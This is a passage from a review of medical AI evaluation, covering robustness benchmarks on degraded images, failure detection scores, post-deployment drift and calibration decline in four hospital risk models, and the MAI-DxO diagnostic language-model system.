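| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

VGG16 was the most accurate network on clean images, but ViT-B/16, a transformer, was clearly the best on degraded ones. DenseNet121 also beat the transformer on clean images, by about one point, but scored almost 13 points lower than it on degraded images.

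VGG16 lost less accuracy than AlexNet (14.6 points against 15.8), but its relative figure is misleading because it is 1.14, which would normally mean a larger loss. This can happen when ratios are averaged. If the baseline loses 1 point to compression and 20 to noise, and another model loses 2 and 10, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, although the other model loses far less overall.

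### Models with little accuracy to lose

Imam and colleagues tested five models that match images with text, using the general-purpose model CLIP as the baseline. They built one of the five, RobustMedCLIP, by tuning the medical model BioMedCLIP on 10% of the clean training images of each kind. Each table cell gives the figure for clean images first, then the figure for degraded ones. The middle columns give errors as a multiple of CLIP's.

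| Images | MedCLIP | BioMedCLIP | UniMedCLIP | RobustMedCLIP | CLIP's accuracy | RobustMedCLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 1.05, 1.07 | 1.11, 1.12 | 1.08, 1.05 | 0.24, 0.70 | 18%, 18% | 80%, 43% |
| Mammograms | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.90, 0.89 | 1.03, 1.05 | 0.67, 0.68 | 41%, 42% | 61%, 61% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.94, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.98 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.63, 0.78 | 38%, 37% | 61%, 51% |
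| Retinal photographs | 2.12, 2.27 | 3.64, 3.72 | 0.97, 1.00 | 0.95, 1.34 | 78%, 79% | 79%, 72% |
| Retinal cross-sections (OCT) | 0.84, 0.94 | 1.05, 1.04 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.69 | 24%, 25% | 68%, 48% |

RobustMedCLIP made the fewest errors on clean images of every kind, and on degraded images of every kind except retinal photographs. By this measure, the most accurate model was usually also the most robust. However, degrading the blood cell images lowered RobustMedCLIP's accuracy by 37 points without lowering CLIP's. CLIP's accuracy was only 18% to begin with, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight cell types.

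Some of the models seem to have given nearly every image the same answer. On retinal photographs with impulse noise, BioMedCLIP was right 20.94% of the time and UniMedCLIP 79.06%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if one model called every eye normal and the other called every eye abnormal. On breast ultrasound images from MedMNIST-C, UniMedCLIP scored 73.08% on the clean set and under each of the seven corruptions. It had the best mean corruption error of the five models there, probably because its answers didn't depend on the image, so corrupting the image couldn't lower its accuracy.

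An average over corruptions can also hide very poor performance on one of them. On chest X-rays from MedMNIST-C, RobustMedCLIP's accuracy was 87% on clean images and averaged 68% across the corruptions. It was 88% when the brightness changed, but only 38% with impulse noise, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between "normal" and "pneumonia".

### What extra training gains

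RobustMedCLIP's advantage comes from tuning that the comparison models did not receive. Imam and colleagues varied the amount of tuning on blood cell images, using only clean ones.

| Share of training images used | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, degraded |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46% | 31% |
| 3% | 66% | 32% |
| 7% | 73% | 45% |
| 10% | 80% | 43% |

Going from 1% to 3% raised accuracy by 20 points on clean images and by one point on degraded images. Going from 7% to 10% raised accuracy on clean images by another seven points but lowered it on degraded images by two. Someone who measured only accuracy on clean images would have thought every step improved the model.

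Another approach is to train on degraded images. Di Salvo and colleagues applied their own corruptions at random during training, which raised a small network's average AUROC on degraded test images by 0.092 from 0.841. But the training and test images had the same types of corruption. When they excluded the tested family of corruptions, such as all types of blur, from training, the gain was 0.040. RandAugment, a general method that applies random changes without using medical knowledge, produced a gain of 0.039. This comparison may slightly favour RandAugment, because it changes brightness and contrast, which are also changed in the test.

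Imam and colleagues tuned their model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added numbers, about 1% of the total, and leaves the original network unchanged. Cui and colleagues found LoRA the least robust of several ways to tune models that outline tumours and other structures. Degraded images reduced the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one by an average of 0.048 after LoRA and 0.025 after retraining the whole network. Most of this difference came from one of their two models. For the other model, common corruptions reduced the overlap by 0.025 after LoRA and 0.021 after full retraining.

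These results are compatible because Imam and colleagues compared a tuned model with untuned ones, while Cui and colleagues compared ways of tuning. A hospital with enough computing power would probably do better to retrain the whole network, but LoRA may still be better than no tuning.

### Larger and newer models

Cui and colleagues also asked five models that accept both images and text questions about medical images. Gemini 2.5 Flash, several versions older than the model in the thermal-camera fall tests, did best on clean images, with 67% correct, but lost 36 points on degraded ones. GPT-4o-mini answered 50% correctly on clean images and lost about six points on degraded ones, where it scored well above Gemini. The medical model MedGemma lost only three points.

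In pathology, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested 12 foundation models on patches of tissue. For each type of change, such as noise or blur, the software searched within a limit for the version that did the most damage, then raised the limit step by step. AUROC averaged over all the steps was about 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom, and 0.6 to 0.75 for changes in staining. For noise, brightness and compression, it was between 0.4 and 0.6, or roughly chance.

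Those figures are a worst case because the noise was chosen to harm each model as much as possible. Ordinary scanner noise would probably do less damage. The comparison between models is more useful. Foundation models held up better than the older networks, but robustness stopped improving beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters, and models with over a billion were sometimes less robust.

Yajnik and colleagues also split each collection so that the test patches looked unlike the training patches. Average AUROC fell by 0.02 in one collection and by 0.23 in another. The second collection had patches from the same patients in both its training and test sets, which had made the ordinary test too easy.

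Some tests measure only whether a model's output stays the same when the image is degraded. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) adds artificial artefacts to brain scans and checks whether a separate program draws the same outlines as before. A program that outlined the same wrong area both times would get a perfect score, so the test measures stability and not accuracy, as the paper acknowledges.

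### How realistic are the corruptions?

The closest thing to a direct test of this in medicine uses real images of different quality from the same patients. In *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence*, Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025) studied a program for detecting early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. They had trained it on sharp, well-lit images from expert centres. For each of 117 new patients, they picked a high-, a moderate- and a low-quality video frame of the same spot. The poorer frames were blurred or dark, or showed a gullet that the doctor had not fully cleaned or expanded.

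Sensitivity was 85% on the high-quality frames, 62% on the moderate ones and 47% on the poor ones. Specificity rose as quality fell, from 67% to 78% to 83%. On poor frames, the program missed more than half the cancers but gave fewer false alarms, so a doctor might have thought it was working better than usual.

The team then tried three improvements, separately and together. The table gives AUROC.

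| Version | High quality | Moderate quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Trained on varied video frames | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Pre-trained on 5 million endoscopy images | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Newer, partly transformer design | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| All three | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Two of these results differ from what artificial corruptions had suggested. In the group's earlier experiments, the endoscopy pre-training had made models more robust to artificial blur and poor lighting. On real frames it raised AUROC at every quality level, but the drop from high to low quality grew from 0.12 to 0.19. The transformer ViT-B/16 was the most robust network in MedMNIST-C, yet here the partly transformer design did worst on low-quality frames. The two networks differ, and one study of 117 patients with hand-picked frames isn't conclusive. Still, a developer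 who relied on artificial corruptions alone could have expected too much from either the pre-training or the transformer design.

Results from other fields are mixed. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compared models that label street scenes for self-driving cars. Models that did well on artificial corruptions overall also tended to do well in real bad weather, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and it was 0.27 between performance on artificial brightness changes and on real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

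Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models. That seems right for the average over all corruptions but too strong for individual ones. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) supports their conclusion for blur, since every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs. But a correlation shows only that the same models do better on both artificial and real corruptions. The loss of accuracy on real corruptions could still be half the loss on artificial ones, or double.

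Simulated motion in brain scans is easier to correct than real motion. Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, asked eight volunteers to lie still for one scan and move their heads during others, then tested programs that remove the effects of movement. Some programs produced almost perfect images after the most severe simulated motion but left visible artefacts after severe real motion. The simulation treats the head as a rigid block and leaves out effects such as the pulsing of the brain and disturbances in the magnetic field. For mild motion, Wang and colleagues think simulation may be the better test, because even the "still" scans contain small artefacts. *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI* (2026) reports that a correction program trained on real patients' movement did better than the same program trained on simulated movement.

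Artificial corruption can also reduce a model's accuracy more than the real condition it imitates. *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making* tested a plant disease model trained on ordinary photographs. The model's balanced accuracy was between 47% and 61% on artificially overexposed images and between 95% and 98% on photographs taken in real, excessive sunlight.

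In pathology, researchers can use existing differences between hospitals instead of simulated ones. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses the PathoROB benchmark, which contains tissue images from 34 medical centres. The benchmark tests whether a model represents images as similar because they show the same kind of tissue or because they came from the same centre. This kind of test includes real scanners and stains, but researchers cannot adjust the severity to find where a model fails.

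Artificial corruptions are good for finding weaknesses and fairly good for comparing models, but they can't predict a clinic's error rate. The benchmarks give every corruption the same weight, whereas a clinic with a badly lit room will get dark photographs every day and may never see impulse noise. A heavy enough blur can also hide the disease altogether. The original label is still correct for the patient, but nobody could make the diagnosis from the image, so the model should decline to give one. The benchmarks count a wrong answer the same way whether the model's confidence was high or low.

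### Accepting some answers and checking the rest

Failure detection lets a model hand over the cases it is likely to get wrong. Most image classifiers end with softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest of these probabilities, called the softmax confidence, is the simplest score for deciding which answers to trust.

Ensembles train several networks and compare or average their answers. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that takes less computation, runs one network many times with random parts switched off. Out-of-distribution detectors measure how far an image lies from the training images, usually using the network's internal values.

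A risk-coverage curve shows how well any of these scores works. Software ranks the cases by the score and accepts only the most confident answers. Coverage is the share of cases it accepts, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

Suppose a model reads ten scans and gets two wrong. If the two wrong answers have the lowest confidence, the risk is zero up to a coverage of 80%, then 1/9 at 90% and 2/10 at 100%. The area is (1/9 + 2/10) / 10, or 0.031. If one wrong answer instead has the sixth-highest confidence and the other still has the lowest, the area rises to 0.075. A score that ranks the scans at random would average 0.2. Because the area also depends on how many errors the model makes, researchers often subtract the lowest area possible at that accuracy, here 0.031,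 and call the remainder the excess area.

Even at a risk of 5%, a model with 80% coverage gives four patients in every 100 a wrong answer that nobody checks. Some newer studies, such as *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), therefore also report generalised risk, the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. Areas from different papers are hard to compare because calculation methods differ. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that its method gives slightly larger values than some others.

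### Does any score beat softmax confidence?

For years, researchers tested ensembles, out-of-distribution detectors and other scores by different rules. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared them on the same tests, mostly with everyday images. No published method beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of conditions. Out-of-distribution detectors did best only when the new images were completely different, such as house numbers shown to a model trained on animals, and did worse than softmax on the subtler changes that hospitals are more likely to encounter.

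The study's one medical dataset contained images of lymph-node tissue. With softmax confidence, the area under the curve for a standard network was 1.0% on familiar data and 14.3% on tissue from elsewhere. Jaeger and colleagues also found that ordinary computer rounding can spoil the score. A very accurate network gives many probabilities so close to 1 that the computer stores them as exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On one set of photographs, the area rose from 0.19% with 64-bit numbers to 0.46% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 1.1% with 16-bit numbers. Storing the scores in a smaller format to save disk space would therefore make failure detection much worse, even though the diagnoses would stay the same.

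Bungert and colleagues ran similar tests on medical images and again found nothing that reliably beat softmax. Their tests included brightness changes, motion blur, noise and stretching. With softmax confidence, these corruptions raised the area from 15.3% to 18.6% for chest X-rays, from 6.7% to 8.2% for lung nodules, and from 13.3% to 55.6% for microscope images of cells. Monte Carlo dropout did slightly better on the corrupted X-rays and nodules, at 17.9% and 7.1%, and slightly worse on the cells.

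The best score also depended on details that no hospital could know in advance. On chest X-rays, dropout helped when the images were too bright and hurt when they were too dark. One method was the best on skin photographs from a New York cancer centre but performed poorly on those from a Barcelona hospital.

Newer tests show the same instability. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested ensembles on tissue images from clinics that had supplied no training data. The paper's own method did best. A rival ensemble became less accurate on the remaining cases as it rejected more of them, because it rejected correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) adjusted the confidence of eight systems for differences in how common each eye disease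 was. This reduced the excess area for all eight systems on one image collection but increased it for six of them on another.

Combining scores doesn't necessarily improve error detection. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, measured how well several scores separated right from wrong answers on small everyday photographs. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.923, and distance from typical training images had 0.822. Combining the distance score with softmax confidence and a closely related score gave 0.881, lower than softmax confidence alone. The test used one network, one image collection and a simple distance measure, with no shift between training and test images.

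Gogulapati also asked how many labelled images a developer needs to guarantee an error rate of at most 5% among accepted answers. With a single threshold fixed in advance, 59 accepted images without an error would be enough for 95% confidence. But Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and allowing for the chance that one would look good by luck raises the number to 171. With 250 labelled images, the guarantee was not possible for either distance-based score. With 1,000, it was possible for a score based on the softmax probabilities, which accepted 85% of the test images with an error rate of 2%. The guarantee covers only images like those used to set the threshold, so it would no longer apply if the camera or the patients changed.

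*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) provides the best evidence that another method can beat softmax. Its method, CANARY, starts from the hundreds of internal values that softmax reduces to one number. It removes the main patterns of variation, which mostly separate the classes and so are already reflected in the softmax confidence. It then checks whether what remains resembles the same remainder in correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines the result with softmax confidence using a weight chosen on clean images.

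CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and altered test set, and was only slightly worse in the other three. Each of the 18 other scores that Shin and Kim tested was clearly worse than softmax in at least some cases. CANARY's gains were modest. The excess area fell from 8.8% to 7.8% for a network with weak softmax confidence, and only from 5.82% to 5.78% for one with good softmax confidence.

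All of these were everyday photographs, and CANARY may work less well on medical images. Shin and Kim acknowledge that it can't detect an error when the image looks like a typical example of the wrong class. Bungert and colleagues found such images among the skin photographs from the New York centre, where some cancers were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. These cancers looked much like the harmless spots, and the classifier classified them as benign with high confidence.

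## Four hospital models followed after deployment

A model that works well on poor images when a hospital installs it can still get worse later, because laboratories replace their tests, nurses get new forms, and the mix of patients changes. In *Validation is not enough*, published in July 2026, Georgy Kopanitsa followed four models in one large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alarm thresholds.

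| System | Task | Data | Patients with the outcome | Label lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Predict transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | Hospital records | About 9% | 1 to 3 days |
| B | Predict sepsis 6 to 12 hours ahead | Hospital records | 6% to 7% | 3 to 14 days |
| C | Support diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics | Laboratory results and records | 14% to 15% | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D | Predict a bad outcome within 30 days | Measurements from CT and MR scans | About 12% | 7 to 30 days |

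The label lag is the delay between a prediction and the label that shows whether it was right. For System D, a patient counts as free of the outcome only after 30 days, so the labels that arrive sooner come mostly from patients who have already had the outcome. An early check using only those labels would be misleading.

A hospital also has to wait until it has enough outcomes. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it to compare predicted and actual risks precisely. If System D made its 68,000 predictions at a steady rate, collecting 200 events would take two or three weeks, and the last outcomes could take another 30 days to arrive. A sudden fault could therefore affect patients for more than six weeks before such a comparison revealed it.

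### Risk estimates and ranking after deployment

Kopanitsa measured calibration by its slope and intercept. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are spread too widely, with high predictions too high compared with low ones. The ideal intercept is 0, and a negative value usually means that the predictions are too high on average. Each cell in the table gives the value at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

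| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

In the first six months, System A's AUROC fell by 0.01, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. Someone who checked only the AUROC would have missed the decline in calibration. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration declines earlier and more consistently than ranking. That fits Systems A and B well, but System D's AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the 95% confidence interval for its calibration slope (0.88 to 1.02) still included 1.

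When a model ranks patients less well, its slope also falls unless its predictions move closer together. If System A's predictions had kept the same spread, the drop in AUROC from 0.82 to 0.78 would have lowered the slope to about 0.85, so weaker ranking explains roughly half of the fall to 0.71.

### What a slope of 0.71 does to a predicted risk

The slope and intercept work on log-odds. A risk of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. If an analyst fits the slope and intercept together, they describe the actual risk like this:

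log-odds of actual risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of predicted risk

With System A's later values, a predicted risk of 80% corresponds to an actual risk of 65% (in log-odds, −0.36 + 0.71 × 1.39 = 0.62).

This calculation is valid only if Kopanitsa fitted the intercept and slope together, and the study doesn't state whether this was so. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* fits them together, while Van Calster and colleagues estimate the intercept separately, with the slope fixed at 1, so that the intercept measures only whether predictions are too high or too low on average. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* also estimates it separately in this way.

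The confidence intervals suggest that Kopanitsa fitted the intercept and slope separately. When events are this rare, fitting them together should give the intercept a clearly wider interval than the slope, but none of the 12 intercept intervals is wider than its matching slope interval. If they were fitted separately, −0.36 is the wrong intercept for the formula. System A's event rate and AUROC imply that the right one is about −0.8, if the log-odds of the predictions follow a bell curve. The table gives the results for both methods.

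| Predicted risk | Actual risk, if fitted together | Actual risk, if fitted separately (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 5% |
| 50% | 41% | 31% |
| 80% | 65% | 55% |

Under both methods, System A greatly overestimated the risk for patients with the highest predictions. The methods give different results for patients with low predictions, who are the majority.

The difference matters for anyone using a fixed threshold. Suppose a ward team wants to review every patient whose actual risk is at least 10%, so it reviews those with a predicted risk of at least 10%. If the numbers were fitted together, patients with predictions between 7% and 10% have actual risks of 10% to 13%, but the team doesn't review them. If they were fitted separately, a prediction of 10% means an actual risk of about 9%, so the team reviews some patients it didn't mean to. Neither mistake affects the AUROC, because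 the order of the patients is the same in both cases.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two British models that predict heart disease and stroke over ten years. Choosing between them by AUROC would have favored the worse model, NICE Framingham, which scored 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011. Because NICE Framingham overestimated risk, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment at the usual threshold of 20%, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

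### Missing inputs and late data

Kopanitsa then looked for measures that changed along with the calibration slope. Some described the patients, such as their age and how many had the outcome. Others described the data supply: the share of inputs missing when the model made its prediction, the delay before data arrived, and changes in which inputs were available.

The decline was much more closely associated with problems in the data supply than with changes in the patients. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a slope 0.42 standard deviations lower. The corresponding figure was 0.35 for late data and 0.05 for changes in patient demographics, and the latter could easily be due to chance. Missing inputs were clearly associated with the slope in all four systems, and late data in all but System C. When Kopanitsa left out one system at a time, the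 data-supply measures explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in the slope, and the patient measures 5% to 7%.

In Systems A and B, the gaps grew most in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms staff had not finished. Such gaps can be especially harmful if the software fills them with normal values, as the intensive-care models did. A hospital can count missing inputs as soon as the model runs, whereas System C's outcomes took up to eight weeks to arrive. Kopanitsa reports that these signals changed before or alongside the decline, but gives no figure for how much warning they provided.

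These are only associations. The regressions adjust for a steady trend over time, but a busy ward might record data late and also treat its patients differently, and either could disturb the predictions. The study has one author and covers one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what happened to any of them. The study also excluded models that the hospital had retrained or given new thresholds, so well-maintained models might do better than these results suggest.

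### Comparing new data with old

Counting missing inputs can't detect a change in the values themselves. Researchers look for such changes with tests that compare recent data with past data and don't need outcomes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) applied such tests to 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived.

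Their best method reduces each X-ray to 512 numbers and adds the classifier's 14 outputs, one for each finding it is trained to detect. It measures the distance between the old and new groups of images, then repeatedly shuffles images between the groups and measures the distance again. If hardly any shuffle produces a distance as large as the original, the method reports drift.

The test detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, while the classifier's AUROC stayed almost level. Kore and colleagues see this as evidence that tracking performance is a poor way to notice drift. However, the AUROC covered 14 older findings, not COVID-19. The classifier may have detected those findings as well as before, in which case the test picked up a real change that did not reduce measured performance. The alarm would still have been useful, because a hospital would want to know that its software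 was reading images from patients with a disease it had never been trained to recognise.

Small hospitals may wait a long time for such a warning. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of men, the test needed 4,000 images to detect a 40% increase and detected nothing with 500. It also detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before the test detected it.

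In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored the outputs of a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor detected drift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, which coincided with a 0.12 drop in AUROC for patients with respiratory disease. It detected no drift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. The switch may have been harmless, or the monitor may have missed it.

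### Harmless alarms and missed harm

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested monitors on a change they knew to be harmless. The last layer of an image classifier turns about a thousand internal values into a few scores, and many combinations of changes to those values do not affect the scores. The team made only such changes, so the scores stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor of the internal values raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the scores raised none.

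They also altered real X-rays in 30 ways, such as adding blur or changing the contrast, and tested two classifiers on them. The monitor of internal values gave an alarm in 97% of cases and the monitor of scores in 52%. The higher rate isn't necessarily better, because some changes did no damage. Calibration even improved in 22 of the 60 combinations of classifier and change.

No single signal predicted every kind of harm. The shift in the average predicted probability was best at predicting errors in the probabilities, but it was worse than a simple average at predicting losses in AUROC. The internal values predicted those losses best. The two classifiers were mediocre on these images, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, and the changes were artificial. However, the same kind of monitor was wrong about the harmless change again in two better classifiers.

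Failing to detect harm is more worrying than a false alarm. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients with a certain set of readings, a model that predicts deaths will overestimate their risk. The readings and the model's scores will look the same as before, so comparing old and new data won't reveal the error, and hospitals can detect it only by checking patients' outcomes.

A monitor can also miss a shift towards a group of patients on whom the model does badly. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of an eye-screening program that hospitals come to use mainly where image quality is low. If nobody records the relevant traits, the shift is hard to see. An audit can also hide a shift if it keeps sampling the groups in their old proportions. In an example from Kore and colleagues, 7 of 90 alerts for men are wrong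 and 2 of 10 for women. The overall error rate is 9%. If women come to make up 90% of the patients, the rate rises to 19%, but an audit that still samples 90 men and 10 women will still give 9%.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another approach estimates how accurate a model is without waiting for outcomes. If a classifier is well calibrated, its average confidence should equal its accuracy. A model that labels three images with confidences of 90%, 80% and 70% should be right 80% of the time.

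Neural networks are usually overconfident, so developers first use old, labelled data to adjust the scores until average confidence matches accuracy. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, show that one adjustment for all classes isn't enough, because a model trained mostly on healthy cases tends to be overconfident when it predicts "healthy" and underconfident when it predicts a rare disease. A single adjustment can correct the overall average while leaving the scores for both groups wrong. The hospital then gets a poor estimate of sensitivity, which depends on the rare cases.

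The tool MOVAL adjusts each class separately and combines several confidence scores. In its developers' tests, it reduced estimation error by 43% for real-world classification tasks and by more than half for outlining structures in images.

The method still assumes that an adjustment made on old data works on new data. Kopanitsa's results give a reason to doubt this for hospital risk models, because the models' calibration deteriorated. If System A gave 100 patients a risk of 80%, the method would put the number going to intensive care at about 80, but the real number would be between 55 and 65. Li and colleagues mainly studied changes in how images are taken, where the assumption may be safer.

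### When a successful alert looks like a mistake

Outcomes can also be misleading, because a useful alert changes them. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis. Doctors treat them early, and 20 develop sepsis instead of 40. In the hospital's records, the model seems to have predicted twice the true risk. If an analyst adjusts the model to match those records, it will give similar patients a risk of 20%. If that is below the alarm threshold, doctors won't treat them early, and 40 of every 100 will develop sepsis again.

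*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a related kind of feedback in a working clinical AI system. The system's outputs influenced the staff's classifications, which then became part of the retraining data and affected how well the new version seemed to perform.

Feedback might explain some of the decline in Kopanitsa's study. The slope fell most in System A, which gives ward teams a list of patients to review, and System B, which sends alerts. Systems C and D only display their results. If staff acted on the warnings and prevented some of the outcomes, high predictions would look too high. But the share of System A's patients who went to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so prevention is unlikely to be the main cause unless the patients also became sicker. A warning could also prompt a doctor to transfer a patient to intensive care, which would make the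 prediction look correct. Kopanitsa acknowledged the feedback problem but didn't model it.

One solution is to check the model only on patients who received no extra treatment, since extra treatment can't have altered their outcomes. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show that this distorts overall measures such as AUROC, because untreated patients mostly have low scores. They instead track outcomes over time among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. If 30% of untreated patients with a 30% prediction used to have the event and 45% now do, the model has begun to underestimate their risk.

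This comparison works if doctors decide whom to treat using only the score and other recorded facts, or if they also use unrecorded facts but the resulting bias stays constant. Neither condition is certain to hold, because doctors' trust in a model changes as they use it. The more they trust it, the fewer high-risk patients go untreated, and the longer the method takes to detect a fault. A hospital could get better data by withholding some alerts at random, but few hospitals would want to withhold sepsis warnings.

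### Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing a model

The simplest repair for a deteriorated model is recalibration. An analyst estimates a new slope and intercept from recent patients and uses them to correct every prediction. This would bring System A's average slope back to 1, but its AUROC would stay at 0.78 because the patients would still be ranked in the same order. It makes sense to check for a broken data supply before recalibrating. If late laboratory results caused the problem and someone later fixes the delay, the corrected predictions will be wrong again.

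Retraining can improve the ranking as well, but it needs more data and carries more risk. Feng and colleagues tested both choices on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, their monitor gave an alarm for the unchanged version, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. Subasri and colleagues found that retraining their model whenever the monitor detected drift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. This figure is probably a mistake, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less. Subasri and colleagues also warn that a retrained model can lose older patterns, fit recent ones too closely, or learn from the effects of its own alerts.

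*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends adjusting the slope and intercept first, and partially or fully retraining the model only if necessary. Both adjustment and retraining require outcomes, which take up to eight weeks to arrive for System C. If missing inputs suddenly doubled, the hospital would have to decide what to do with the model while it waited for them.

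Withdrawing a model is quick and requires no outcome data. Michigan did this when it switched off its Epic sepsis alerts early in the pandemic. But withdrawal also removes the warnings that are still correct, and System A still ranked patients fairly well at its worst. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists restricting a model's use as an option. A ward team could hide System A's percentages and review the 20 patients with the highest scores each day. That would keep the team's workload steady and rely only on the ranking, but the team wouldn't know whether the twenty-first patient also needed attention.

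## Language models that diagnose

The four hospital models each predicted one outcome, and staff could later compare the prediction with what happened to the patient. A language model produces text that can include questions, suggested tests or diagnoses for almost any illness, so a hospital has no single outcome to check it against.

Some of the best published results come from MAI-DxO, a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then gives a diagnosis. Microsoft researchers reported on it in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right on 36% with textbooks and online references, and on 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

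### How MAI-DxO reaches a diagnosis

Most earlier tests gave the model a tidy summary of the case and a list of possible answers. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft told Reuters, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in an earlier version of the study. Each case starts with a description of two or three sentences, for example of a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils. The doctor or AI system can then ask a question, order a specific test or commit to a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and gives only the information that the question or test would have revealed. Another model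 grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. When doctors graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the grading model on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five roles:

- One role keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates it after each finding.
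- One picks up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart.
- One argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that doesn't fit.
- One objects to expensive tests that would add little.
- One checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's model o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics and ordered a brain scan among other tests. It got the diagnosis wrong, at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the five roles, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the answer with a blood test, for a total of $795.

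DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* paper, gives figures for the NEJM cases with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |
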